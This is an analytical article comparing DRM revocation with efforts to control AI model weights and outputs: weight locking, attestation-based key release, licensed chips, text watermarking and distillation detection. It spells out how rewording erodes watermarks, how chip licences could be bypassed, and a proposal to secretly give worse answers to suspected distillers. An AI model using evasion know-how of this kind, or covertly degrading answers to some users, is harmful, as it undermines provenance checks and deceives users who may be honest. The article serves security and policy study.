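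More recent thefts have involved code and documents. In May 2026 hackers stole source code and internal repositories from Mistral and threatened to leak them, according to OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026). Mistral said that its core systems and user data were unaffected. Ding, a former Google engineer, copied more than two thousand pages of confidential information about AI to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The US Department of Justice first charged him in March 2024, almost a year after the copying ended, and he has since been found guilty. Stolen code and plans can save a competitor years of work, but the competitor still has to train a model, whereas stolen weights are ready to use.

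In the reported intrusion into Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the intruders used the model on a server, so Anthropic could still shut them out. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies, but David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of their employees probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. If Anthropic had sent the weights to those companies, one dishonest or careless employee could have made the loss permanent. Gipiškis and colleagues add that leaks become harder to trace as more people get access to the weights.

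Developers therefore concentrate on preventing the first copy. Shah and colleagues want to limit how many people can access the weights on their own authority. Engineers would work on a model through interfaces, without handling the file, and the developer could then focus on securing those interfaces. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Because weight files are large, such a limit slows theft. A fast data-centre connection of 10 gigabits per second could carry LLaMA's 130 gigabytes out in under two minutes. At one megabyte per second, the transfer would take 36 hours, giving the security team time to notice.

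### What a recall could mean

Official reports mostly accept that nobody can take back published weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks as spreading "internationally and irreversibly" after release. It calls for developers to filter dangerous material out of training data and to test a model for the worst misuse before publishing it, including misuse by people who deliberately retrain it. It also calls for tools to trace where a harmful model came from. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report comparing the EU, the US, China and the UK, agrees and finds large differences in safety practice between developers and between countries.

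Developers may still have good reasons to publish weights that can't be revoked. Hospitals can run an open model without sending patients' data to another company, and researchers can examine it in ways an API doesn't allow. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, for the view that such benefits may outweigh the added risk. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence didn't yet justify restrictions, but recommended that the government prepare to monitor open models and act if they became more dangerous. After a release, though, the government could act only on people, websites and hardware.

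Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. For AI systems, the Act defines a withdrawal as stopping further supply, and a recall as getting the system back from those who have it, taking it out of service or disabling it.

A company that hosts its model can cut off access within minutes, but one that has published its weights can't disable copies on private computers. It can withdraw the model by closing its download page and asking the large hosting sites to do the same. It can also ask businesses to stop using the model, and most would probably comply because they have lawyers advising them and reputations to protect.

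Tse and colleagues conclude that developers of open models should set stricter limits before release, since they can't rely on controls afterwards. A developer that keeps its weights closed may still gain little if a competitor releases its own. Gipiškis and colleagues observe that one unrestricted release of an equally capable model is enough to undermine careful developers' restrictions, because the people they shut out will use that model instead.

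### Models locked with missing weights

Some researchers have tried to make the weights useless without a secret key, so that a leaked file would be more like an encrypted disc. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called ADALOC, which uses some of the model's own weights as the key.

A small share of a model's weights usually has most of the influence on its answers. ADALOC finds such a group, records each weight's position and value, and sets those weights to zero in the file. The recorded list is the key, and the user unlocks the model by writing the values back.

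Suppose a model had only five weights: 0.2, 1.5, −0.1, 0.4 and −2.0. If the second and fifth matter most, the locked file contains 0.2, 0, −0.1, 0.4 and 0, and the key is "position 2: 1.5; position 5: −2.0". When the developer retrains the model, ADALOC leaves the locked file unchanged and updates only the values in the key, which might become "position 2: 1.7; position 5: −1.8".

Restricting the changes in this way fixes a weakness of older methods, where retraining could change weights throughout the file and restore the model's abilities even without the key. Wang and colleagues tested this on six image and text datasets, with six common kinds of neural network. Before ADALOC, locked models still scored between 76% and 93% without the key after retraining. ADALOC brought this close to random guessing. On CIFAR-100, a test of sorting pictures into 100 categories, accuracy without the key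 was 1.02%, compared with 1% for guessing. With the key, the models did at least as well as ones retrained in the ordinary way.

These were fairly small models that classify pictures or text, so the results don't show that the method would protect a large chatbot. Wang and colleagues also mention an estimate that a supercomputer might need millions of years to work out the missing values, but an attacker only needs values that work well enough. The paper accounts for this by letting the attacker retrain the locked model with a limited amount of suitable data. A government or large company that had stolen a valuable model might have much more data.

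Even perfect encryption protects a model only from people who never get the key. A customer who has decrypted the model can save the complete file and keep using it without the developer. Everyone with the same encrypted file also has the same key, so the developer can't revoke one customer's key separately. If one customer publishes the key, anyone with a copy of the file can decrypt it. CSS, the encryption system used on DVDs, had the same problem.

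ADALOC could still support a weak form of revocation, though the paper doesn't describe it that way. Each update arrives as a new key, so the developer could stop sending keys to a customer it no longer trusts. That customer would keep the current model but miss the next one, much as a player with expired keys can still play old discs. But if another customer shares the new key, it will work on the excluded customer's existing copy.

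In *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, Lederer, Mayer and Rauber (2023) reviewed 36 ways of protecting models, including several kinds of lock. One lock shuffles the pixels of every picture in a secret order before it reaches the model, and another requires a serial number. Lederer and colleagues found that most papers on such locks didn't discuss how to manage or revoke the secrets. They considered this a significant omission because locked models are usually meant to run on the customer's own equipment. Wang and colleagues don't cover this either, since they leave the storage and release of keys to trusted hardware.

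### Asking permission for every answer

A developer would have more control if the user needed something new from it each time. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, propose a model that anyone can download but that gives good answers only with the owner's permission. It would work like this:

1. The user's computer calculates a short fingerprint of the question and sends it to the model's owner.
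2. If the owner approves, it uses its secret key to turn the fingerprint into a permission token, which is valid only for that question.
3. The user gives the question and the token to the model, which runs on the user's own computer.
4. With a valid token, the model answers normally. Without one, it gives a poor or meaningless answer.

To cut someone off, the owner stops issuing tokens to them. Revocation would be as fast as for an API key, and the user's questions would never leave their computer.

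Someone with the whole model file can find and delete a revocation check that runs before the model. The check therefore has to be mixed so deeply into the model's calculations that removing it ruins the model.

Cheng and colleagues prove that a model's weights can in principle be revoked after they have been copied, if indistinguishability obfuscation exists for that model. This is a very strong form of software scrambling that hides how a program works even from someone who has all of its code. Nobody has made it anywhere near efficient enough to run a large language model.

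They also prove that no scheme can resist an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited answers, because such an attacker can rebuild the model from its answers alone. For a more limited attacker, they show that about C(d + log(1/δ))/ε² authorised answers are enough to train a copy. Here d measures how complex the model is, ε is the average squared error the attacker will accept, δ is the chance that the attempt fails, and C is a constant. Halving the acceptable error raises this number about fourfold. An owner could limit how many answers each customer gets, but customers can get around the limit by pooling their answers.

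OML 1.0, the system the paper builds, is more modest than the full idea, which Cheng and colleagues expect to need years of further research. It hides a fingerprint in each copy, a secret pattern of behaviour that identifies who received it, and adds financial penalties for breaking the rules. They call this "next-day security" because it catches unauthorised use afterwards rather than preventing it. This is closer to Blu-ray's traitor tracing than to its key revocation. It may work well for a company that has paid a deposit, but it won't deter an anonymous thief.

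Privacy and safety also conflict in the full design. Cheng and colleagues suggest that owners could use tokens to enforce safety rules. But if the owner sees only a fingerprint of each question, it can refuse a particular customer without being able to tell whether that customer is asking how to make a nerve agent. The owner would have to read the question to judge it, and the user would then lose much of the reason for running the model at home.

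### Weights that only approved hardware can decrypt

Special hardware is a more practical way to keep a user from saving an unlocked copy. Lederer and colleagues describe an early version, in which a secret stored in a chip determines whether the signals in parts of the network are positive or negative. Anyone can have the file, but the model works properly only on a machine with the right chip.

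The approach that AI companies are now taking, confidential computing, uses ordinary encryption. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory, often called an enclave, that even the owner or administrator of the machine shouldn't be able to read. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the decryption key only to machines that can show they have such an area and are running approved software. Suppose a hospital wants to run a developer's model in its own building:

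1. **Delivery.** The developer sends the hospital an encrypted weights file and keeps the key on its own server. The hospital can copy the file as often as it likes, but it can't read it.
2. **Measurement.** When the hospital's machine starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the firmware (the basic software that controls the hardware) and of the program that will run the model. Changing even one character of either changes the fingerprint.
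3. **Signed report.** The chip puts these measurements in a report, together with the firmware's version number and a fresh random number from the developer's server. It signs the report with a private key that is supposed never to leave the chip. A certificate from the manufacturer shows that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip, and the random number prevents the hospital from reusing an old report.
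4. **Policy check.** The developer's server verifies the signature and makes sure that the manufacturer hasn't revoked the certificate. It then compares the measurements with its list of approved software, checks that the firmware is recent enough, and confirms that the hospital is still a customer.
5. **Key release.** If everything is in order, the server sends the key in a form that only that protected area can read. The chip decrypts the weights there and runs the model.

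Steps 2 and 3 are attestation. Large models run mainly on graphics processors, so both those chips and the machine's main processor have to attest.

The resemblance to AACS is closest when the firmware is out of date. When a manufacturer fixes a flaw in a chip's firmware, the developer's server can stop sending keys to machines that haven't installed the fix. AMD's server processors can prove that they have installed it because they calculate their signing key from a secret in the chip and the firmware's version number, so a chip with old firmware can't produce a newer version's signature. An honest operator installs the update and gets a new signing key, much as a PlayStation 3 owner gets a new Blu-ray key. An operator who doesn't update can't open the weights the next time the machine needs a key.

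| | Blu-ray player | Machine running encrypted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Secret in the machine | Device keys | The chip's private signing key |
| What refuses an outdated machine | The Media Key Block on a new disc | The developer's server |
| What the machine loses | New films | Any model whose key it has to request again, old or new |
| How an honest owner recovers | A software update with new device keys | A firmware update that leads to a new signing key |
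| What nobody can undo | Films that someone has already decrypted | Weights that someone has already taken out of the protected area |

Encrypting model weights improves on Blu-ray discs if the machine has to request the key from the AI developer, because the developer can then refuse the key to a file it delivered years ago.

The more often the machine has to request the key, the sooner a cancelled customer loses access. If the approved program deletes the key after 24 hours, the hospital can keep using the model for at most a day after the developer refuses to renew. The hospital can't remove this rule, because an altered program would have a different fingerprint and wouldn't get the key. However, the program needs a clock that the hospital can't set back. Short periods also have the same drawback as with API tokens, because every customer loses the model if the developer's server is down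 for more than a day.

Like AACS LA, the developer must also decide how quickly to cut off honest users whose systems are out of date. If it refuses outdated firmware on the day a patch comes out, hospitals that need a week to test the patch lose access to their model in the meantime. Waiting avoids this but lets machines with a known flaw keep receiving keys.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, describes a system of this kind meant to protect both the developer's weights and the customer's data. In the same year Google announced that customers could run its Gemini models in their own data centres on Nvidia hardware with confidential computing. Google's Private AI Compute uses similar technology to run models such as Gemini in enclaves on Google's own AI chips, but its main purpose is to protect users' data from Google, which operates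 the servers, and from Google's staff.

Wang and colleagues object that an enclave protects the place where a model runs rather than the model itself, so a full copy can still escape after a developer distributes it. They are right if the developer ever gives customers a readable file. If the file is encrypted everywhere outside the chip, a thief who copies it gets nothing useful, but the chip or the approved program could still leak the decrypted weights. Researchers have broken hardware of this kind more than once, and manufacturers have had to repair it and replace its keys.

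Someone who extracted the weights before such a repair has an ordinary file that later checks can't disable. Adding a lock such as ADALOC wouldn't help much in that case, because the chip needs the missing weights in memory to run the model, and an attacker who can read that memory would find them there too. Wang and colleagues exclude hardware attacks from their threat model.

A developer can use attestation to withdraw a model from customers who have never broken the protection, which is most of them. This doesn't work for an open-weight model, because the developer has already given everyone the readable file.

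### Chips that need a new licence

A copied model still needs hardware to run on, and the largest models need a lot of it, so Tse and colleagues think misuse of the most capable open models will be concentrated among well-resourced groups. Some researchers have proposed controlling the hardware, using AI chips that stop working unless someone renews their permission. This is the closest proposal to the PlayStation 3's expiring key.

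Aarne, Fist and Withers set out one version in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A security module on the chip would check that its firmware was current and, where the rules required it, that the chip had a valid operating licence. If either was out of date, the module would limit or block the chip. The main purpose was to enforce US export controls. If a smuggler moved a chip to a forbidden buyer, the issuer would refuse to renew its licence.

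In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), Petrie described a simpler design that manufacturers might be able to add to existing chips with a firmware update. A regulator would sign a licence for a particular chip and a limited amount of use. The chip would check the signature, make sure that nobody had used the licence before, and work until the allowance ran out. The owner could deliver the licence as a file, so the chip wouldn't have to be online. This requires three things that Petrie believed Nvidia's H100 chip already had:

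- a check that the firmware is genuine;
- protection against reinstalling older firmware that doesn't ask for a licence;
- secure memory in which the chip can record the licences it has used.

A missing chip would keep working until its current licence expired, which would take 15 days on average with 30-day licences. Unlike a PlayStation 3 with an expired key, a chip with an expired licence could lose all its functions, including those unrelated to AI safety.

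Governments and industry have moved towards checking where chips are, which is a weaker control than a licence that expires. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location, but it didn't propose such a licence. Nvidia, the largest maker of these chips, has built optional software that lets customers check where their chips are, but the company rejects remote shutdown. In August 2025 its security chief, David Reber, wrote that its chips have no kill switches and shouldn't have them.

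Reber compared a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, which illustrates the objection that owners would lose control of things they have paid for. A hospital or university abroad would depend on a foreign regulator to keep its computers running. In June 2026 a single letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone. Customers only rented those models, but a licence issuer could also switch off hardware that customers own. AACS LA must give reasons from a fixed list and can be taken to arbitration, and chip owners could reasonably demand at least the same protections.

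Nvidia also argues that a kill switch would give hackers a target. A thief who copied the key that signs the licences could license any chip, and the regulator would have to replace the verification key in every chip to stop this. An attacker could also do damage without stealing anything, by keeping the licensing system offline until licences began to run out. Longer licences would reduce that danger but would also give a smuggler more time to use the chips.

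The remaining objection is that someone with physical access to a chip might defeat a licence enforced only by firmware. Petrie accepted this, but thought that the equipment could be expensive and the attack hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. That is a good argument about training a large new model, which takes thousands of chips, but a much weaker one about running a model that somebody has already trained and copied. LLaMA's 130 gigabytes fit in the memory of two H100s, so a thief would have to defeat the licence on only two chips, or find two older ones that never needed a licence.

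## Why can AI outputs not be tied to a device?

Even a developer that can lock its weights to approved chips has to send customers the model's answers, because those are what they pay for. It can refuse a customer's next request, but it can't take back answers it has already sent.

Blu-ray's AACS system ties a film to licensed players only while the film is encrypted. Once a player has decrypted it, anyone who captures the picture and sound has a copy that works on any device. An AI answer travels over an encrypted connection, but it loses that protection as soon as it arrives, when the user's computer turns it into ordinary text that the user can read, copy or paste into a program. Cancelling the user's key or account afterwards has no effect on that text.

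An AI answer is therefore comparable to a decrypted film, and the film industry has put a lot of work into controlling those.

### From the player to the screen

AACS LA lets a licensed player send video only through approved types of output. Players made after 2010 had to limit analogue video to standard definition, unless the model was already on sale. After 2013, manufacturers could no longer make or sell players that sent protected films over analogue video connections. The rules for sound are looser. A player may still send it over an analogue cable, or digitally without encryption at up to 48,000 samples a second, slightly above the rate of a music CD.

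For pictures, the usual protection is HDCP (High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection), which encrypts the signal on the cable between the player and the television. Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* describes how the two devices agree on a key. Each has a public key, which anyone may know, and a private key. A central authority calculates the private key from the public key and a master key that nobody else is supposed to have. The devices then take three steps:

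1. The player and the television send each other their public keys.
2. Each combines its own private key with the other's public key. The calculations differ, but they give the same result because both private keys came from the same master key.
3. The player uses this shared result to encrypt the picture, and the television uses it to decrypt the picture.

A device with an invented private key gets a different result in step 2, so it can't read the signal.

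In September 2010 somebody posted the HDCP master key online. Anyone could use it to calculate the private key of any device, so an eavesdropper could decrypt the picture on the cable, and an unlicensed manufacturer could build devices that licensed ones would accept. Intel, which developed HDCP, confirmed within days that the key was genuine, according to Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*. Crosby and colleagues had warned of a weakness in the design in 2001.

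HDCP had a form of revocation. New discs carried a list of revoked devices, and licensed equipment would not connect to those devices. This could block a single leaked device key, but it was useless once anyone could make new keys from the master key, which was a root secret like the PlayStation 3's signing key.

According to TechSpot, Intel argued that HDCP would remain effective because several hundred licensed manufacturers would keep using it and US copyright law offered remedies against anyone who sold a device to get around it. Princeton CITP also expected little to change for consumers, because it thought HDCP had always been less a security system than a way of shaping the electronics market. The industry replaced the broken version with HDCP 2, a new design that relies on standard encryption, according to Cryptography Engineering's *Reposted* (2012).

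No version of HDCP can protect the picture once the television displays it, because the viewer has to be able to see it. Someone can always film the screen, though the copy will look worse than the original.

### A watermark that players have to check for

The studios responded to this with a mark that stays in the film after decryption. AACS uses an audio watermark called Cinavia, made by Verance. It is a pattern in the soundtrack that software can detect but listeners shouldn't notice. Philips' *What is Cinavia from Verance and how does it work?* (2017) says that all Blu-ray players have had to check for it since February 2012.

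AACS LA defines two kinds of mark. A "No Home Use" mark goes into versions not meant for home viewing, such as cinema prints, unfinished cuts and copies for airlines. If a licensed player finds this mark on a disc, it stops playback. A "Trusted Source" mark goes into films sold to the public. A player ignores this mark on a properly protected disc, but on an unprotected one it treats the disc as a copy and mutes the sound for at least 15 seconds, and for longer if it detects the mark again.

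The player needs fairly strong evidence before it mutes the sound. For a film of an hour or more, the standard test divides the soundtrack into 200-second sections and requires the Trusted Source mark in at least seven of nine consecutive sections. That takes at least 1,400 seconds, so someone watching a copy sees about 23 minutes before the sound goes off. The player then displays a message, which must not attribute the muting to the studios.

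The watermark is the one part of AACS that can affect a film after someone has decrypted it. It works without an internet connection, no matter whose keys the pirate used. But the player has to check for it, and players do so only because their manufacturers signed AACS LA's licence. An unlicensed playback program can ignore the watermark, and the licence requires a check only for films that the player reads from a disc.

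AACS LA could impose the check because manufacturers need its keys to play Blu-ray films. An AI provider cannot impose one on the companies that make word processors, web browsers or printers, because those companies do not need its permission to display or print text.

### How a text watermark works

AI providers can also mark their outputs. In text, the mark has to be in the choice of words, because text has no soundtrack to hide a pattern in. Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland proposed a simple method in 2023.

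A language model writes one word (or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next word a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities. To add the watermark, the provider's software combines a secret key with the previous word and uses the result to divide the vocabulary into two halves, called green and red. It then makes the green words somewhat more likely. The software divides the vocabulary again at each step, so no word is always green.

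Suppose the model has written "The hotel was very" and is equally likely to continue with "quiet", which is green, or "calm", which is red. If the software multiplies the weight of green words by 2.33, the chance of "quiet" rises from 50% to 70%. A reader won't notice, because both words fit.

Anyone with the key can later recreate the divisions and count the green words. In an unwatermarked text of n words, about half will be green by chance, with a standard deviation of √n/2. For 200 words, that means about 100 green words, give or take 7. If every choice were as open as the one between "quiet" and "calm", a watermarked text of that length would have about 140, which is 5.7 standard deviations higher. An unwatermarked text would score that high about once in 130 million times.

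The bias has less effect when one word is much more likely than the others. If the model gives "Paris" a 99% probability of being the next word and "Paris" is red, the same bias lowers that probability only to about 98%. Short answers, factual answers and computer code therefore carry a weaker mark than a long essay.

Editing weakens the mark too. Changing a word also affects the word after it, because the software used the old word to divide the vocabulary for the next one. The following table continues the example and assumes that replacement words are green half the time:

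| Text | Green words | Chance that an unmarked text scores as high |
|---|---|---|
| 200 words, unedited | 140 | 1 in 130 million |
| 200 words, second half rewritten | 120 | 1 in 350 |
| 200 words, half of them replaced at random | 110 | 1 in 11 |
| 2,000 words, half of them replaced at random | 1,100 | 1 in 240,000 |

Replacing half the words in a short answer nearly erases its watermark, but the watermark may still be detectable in a long document edited the same way. Having another AI model reword the whole text is easier than editing by hand and can leave even less of the original wording.

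Google watermarks text from its Gemini models with a related method called SynthID. In 2024 it reported a test on nearly 20 million Gemini answers, in which users rated watermarked and unwatermarked answers about equally. OpenAI said that year that it had built a text watermark that worked well after small edits but much less well after another model reworded the text.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text, sound, images and video in a way that software can detect, as far as this is technically feasible. It exempts tools that only help with standard editing. The requirement took effect in August 2026, with a few extra months for systems already on the market. Its purpose is to let people find out that something came from an AI system. The Act doesn't require any device to refuse marked text, so it has no equivalent of a Blu-ray player that mutes a copied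 film.

### Tracing a text to a customer

A provider that uses one secret key for all its customers can show that a text probably came from its model, but not who asked for it. *Workflows for Embedding Content Protection Watermarks in Theatrical Soundtracks* similarly distinguishes protective watermarks such as Cinavia, which can stop a film from playing, from forensic watermarks, which help trace stolen copies. The sequence keys on Blu-ray discs also help trace copies.

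A provider could trace text by giving each customer a different watermark key and testing a suspicious document against all of them. The more keys it tests, the more likely one is to match by chance. In the example, a text that didn't come from the model has a one-in-130-million chance of matching a given key. With a million customers, the chance that it matches at least one customer's key is about one in 130. The provider would therefore need longer texts or stronger marks to trace a customer than to detect AI writing.

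Even without a watermark, the provider could search its records for the same text, if it keeps them long enough. Film studios can't do this, because they never see what a player decrypts. Heavy rewording defeats both watermarks and searches, though the provider might still recognise the ideas or the structure of a program.

Either method identifies an account, which may be stolen or registered under a false name. If the provider finds the right person, it can close the account and perhaps go to court, but the text stays wherever that person has put it.

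### When the answers help to build another model

Millions of a model's answers can contain a good deal of what makes it valuable, even though a single answer contains very little. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, stores its answers, and trains another model to answer the same way. The strong model can also score several answers that the new model writes to the same question, and training then makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

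AI companies routinely train smaller, cheaper models on the outputs of their own larger ones. The dispute is about doing this with a competitor's model without permission. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to a US House committee accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models. According to Bloomberg's report in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting around its defences.

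Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave figures. It accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company | Exchanges | What it was after | Evidence that Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, scoring of answers, ways to avoid politically sensitive replies | Shared payment methods and timing; request data that led to particular researchers |
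| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, use of tools and computers, vision | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. Google has described a smaller case of 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

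In September, three US government agencies repeated and extended the charge. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. They describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of getting this data.

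They also write that Moonshot trained its Kimi-K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released only that June. If the agencies are right, neither Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers nor the government's order to exclude foreigners kept Fable 5's answers out of a Chinese competitor's training data.

China's foreign ministry rejected the accusations, as Stan (2026) reported in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. The commerce ministry called them groundless and without legal basis. It argued that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation and that the United States was applying a double standard, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*. The ministry also threatened countermeasures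 if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

The ministry is right that the technique is common, as Anthropic and the US agencies accept. But that is not a response to the complaint about false accounts and broken terms of use.

### What detection can show

Anthropic's 16 million exchanges average about 670 per account. A programmer who sends 30 requests a day would reach that number in just over three weeks, so many of the accounts may have looked ordinary. Individual prompts can look ordinary too, such as Anthropic's example of one asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. The campaigns stood out because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

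A provider can usually recognise distillation only after it has given away a lot of answers. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax relatively early, before the company had released the model it was training, but MiniMax had already sent millions of requests. When Anthropic launched a new model during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The resellers that supply such access replace each banned account with a new one, and one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

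This kind of evidence can show who sent the requests, but not how much the answers improved the finished model, because Anthropic doesn't see how a competitor trains its models. A company might collect 13 million exchanges and find most of them useless. OpenAI and Anthropic also have a commercial interest in this question, and Anthropic uses its findings to argue for chip export controls it already supported.

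The US agencies' report lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But both American models came out in the second half of 2025, months after R1. The agencies may be referring to later versions of R1 and V3. The error, if it is one, doesn't undermine the rest of the charge, but it suggests that readers shouldn't rely on every item in the report's lists of models.

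A watermark could leave evidence in a model trained on a provider's outputs. Researchers at Meta showed in 2024 that a model trained on watermarked text picks up a faint version of the watermark's bias, which a statistical test can detect. This would help a provider prove that a competitor had trained on its answers, as long as the competitor hadn't reworded them first, but it wouldn't disable the competitor's model.

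### Making copied answers less useful

If a provider can't take back its answers, it can try to make them less useful for training. One way is to hide the reasoning that led to them, since reasoning is especially valuable to a competitor. Anthropic reports that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning, and that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the steps that might have led to a finished answer. But hiding the reasoning makes it harder for an honest customer to check the answer for mistakes.

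NSA, CISA and FBI go further and recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" to customers they suspect of distillation. Worse answers might spoil the training data without revealing that the provider has noticed. But if the provider suspects the wrong customer, it would be secretly giving bad answers to an honest one. Anthropic had to apologise for something similar in June, when it restricted Fable 5's help with developing AI models without telling users. A visible refusal would be fairer, although a distiller who saw it would know to move to another account.

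A campaign that spreads its requests over several providers may look small to each of them, so the agencies want providers, cloud companies and resellers to share what they see. Security Management's *Distillation AI Systems* reports that the White House had promised to support this in an April memo by its science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Lawfare doubted that the plan would frighten Chinese companies much.

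Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios also argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last. This is plausible if a company depends on copying. Like a Blu-ray owner who wants new films, it needs new answers each time the leading models improve, and MiniMax's quick switch to Anthropic's new model is consistent with this. Better detection could then make such a company fall behind. But the company keeps the model it has already trained, and may learn enough from building it to need less help with the next one.

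If a company trains a model by unauthorised distillation and publishes the weights, nobody can withdraw them. Anthropic warns that models trained this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, because a company that wants Claude's coding ability has no reason to collect its refusals. But the developers could add their own safeguards, and Anthropic presents no tests of how the accused companies' models behave.

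### Could the answers stay inside a controlled application?

One objection is that AI answers are unlocked only because providers choose to send them that way. A provider could instead show them in its own application, with copying, printing and screenshots disabled, and delete them when it closes the account. Companies already use software like this for confidential documents. With attested hardware, the provider could also check that the application was genuine before sending it anything.

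Tying outputs to a device would do very little to stop someone who wants one dangerous answer. A person typing 40 words a minute can copy out a 500-word answer in under 13 minutes, and photographing the screen takes a second. People can also remember what they have read. Retyped text is exactly as good as the original, whereas a film recorded off a screen loses quality.

A controlled application would protect the model from distillation much better than it would protect any one answer from being copied. Retyping 16 million answers of that length would take about 1,700 years of full-time work. A distiller would automate the job with cameras or with software that operates the application and reads the screen, but that is slower and easier to notice than collecting text through an API.

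Tying outputs to a device would prevent most of what people use AI for. A programmer has to put the code a model writes into a program and run it. A travel company buys answers to show visitors on its website, and a translator has to deliver the translation to a client. API customers couldn't use a locked application at all, because an API exists to pass the answer to another program.

Customers would also depend on the provider for access to their past work. When Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its users kept everything it had written for them. If those outputs had existed only in a locked application tied to the model, hospitals could have lost notes and software companies could have lost code that evening.

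The approach makes more sense when the customer needs something done and doesn't need the text. A provider could run a model on its servers to search a company's software for security flaws, then hand over only the repairs and withhold any code that shows how to exploit the flaws. It could also host a program the model has written, so that the customer can use the program without receiving its code. The provider could switch the program off at any time, as it can with the model. But a repair can reveal the flaw it fixes, and a customer who relies on a hosted program can't move it to another company.
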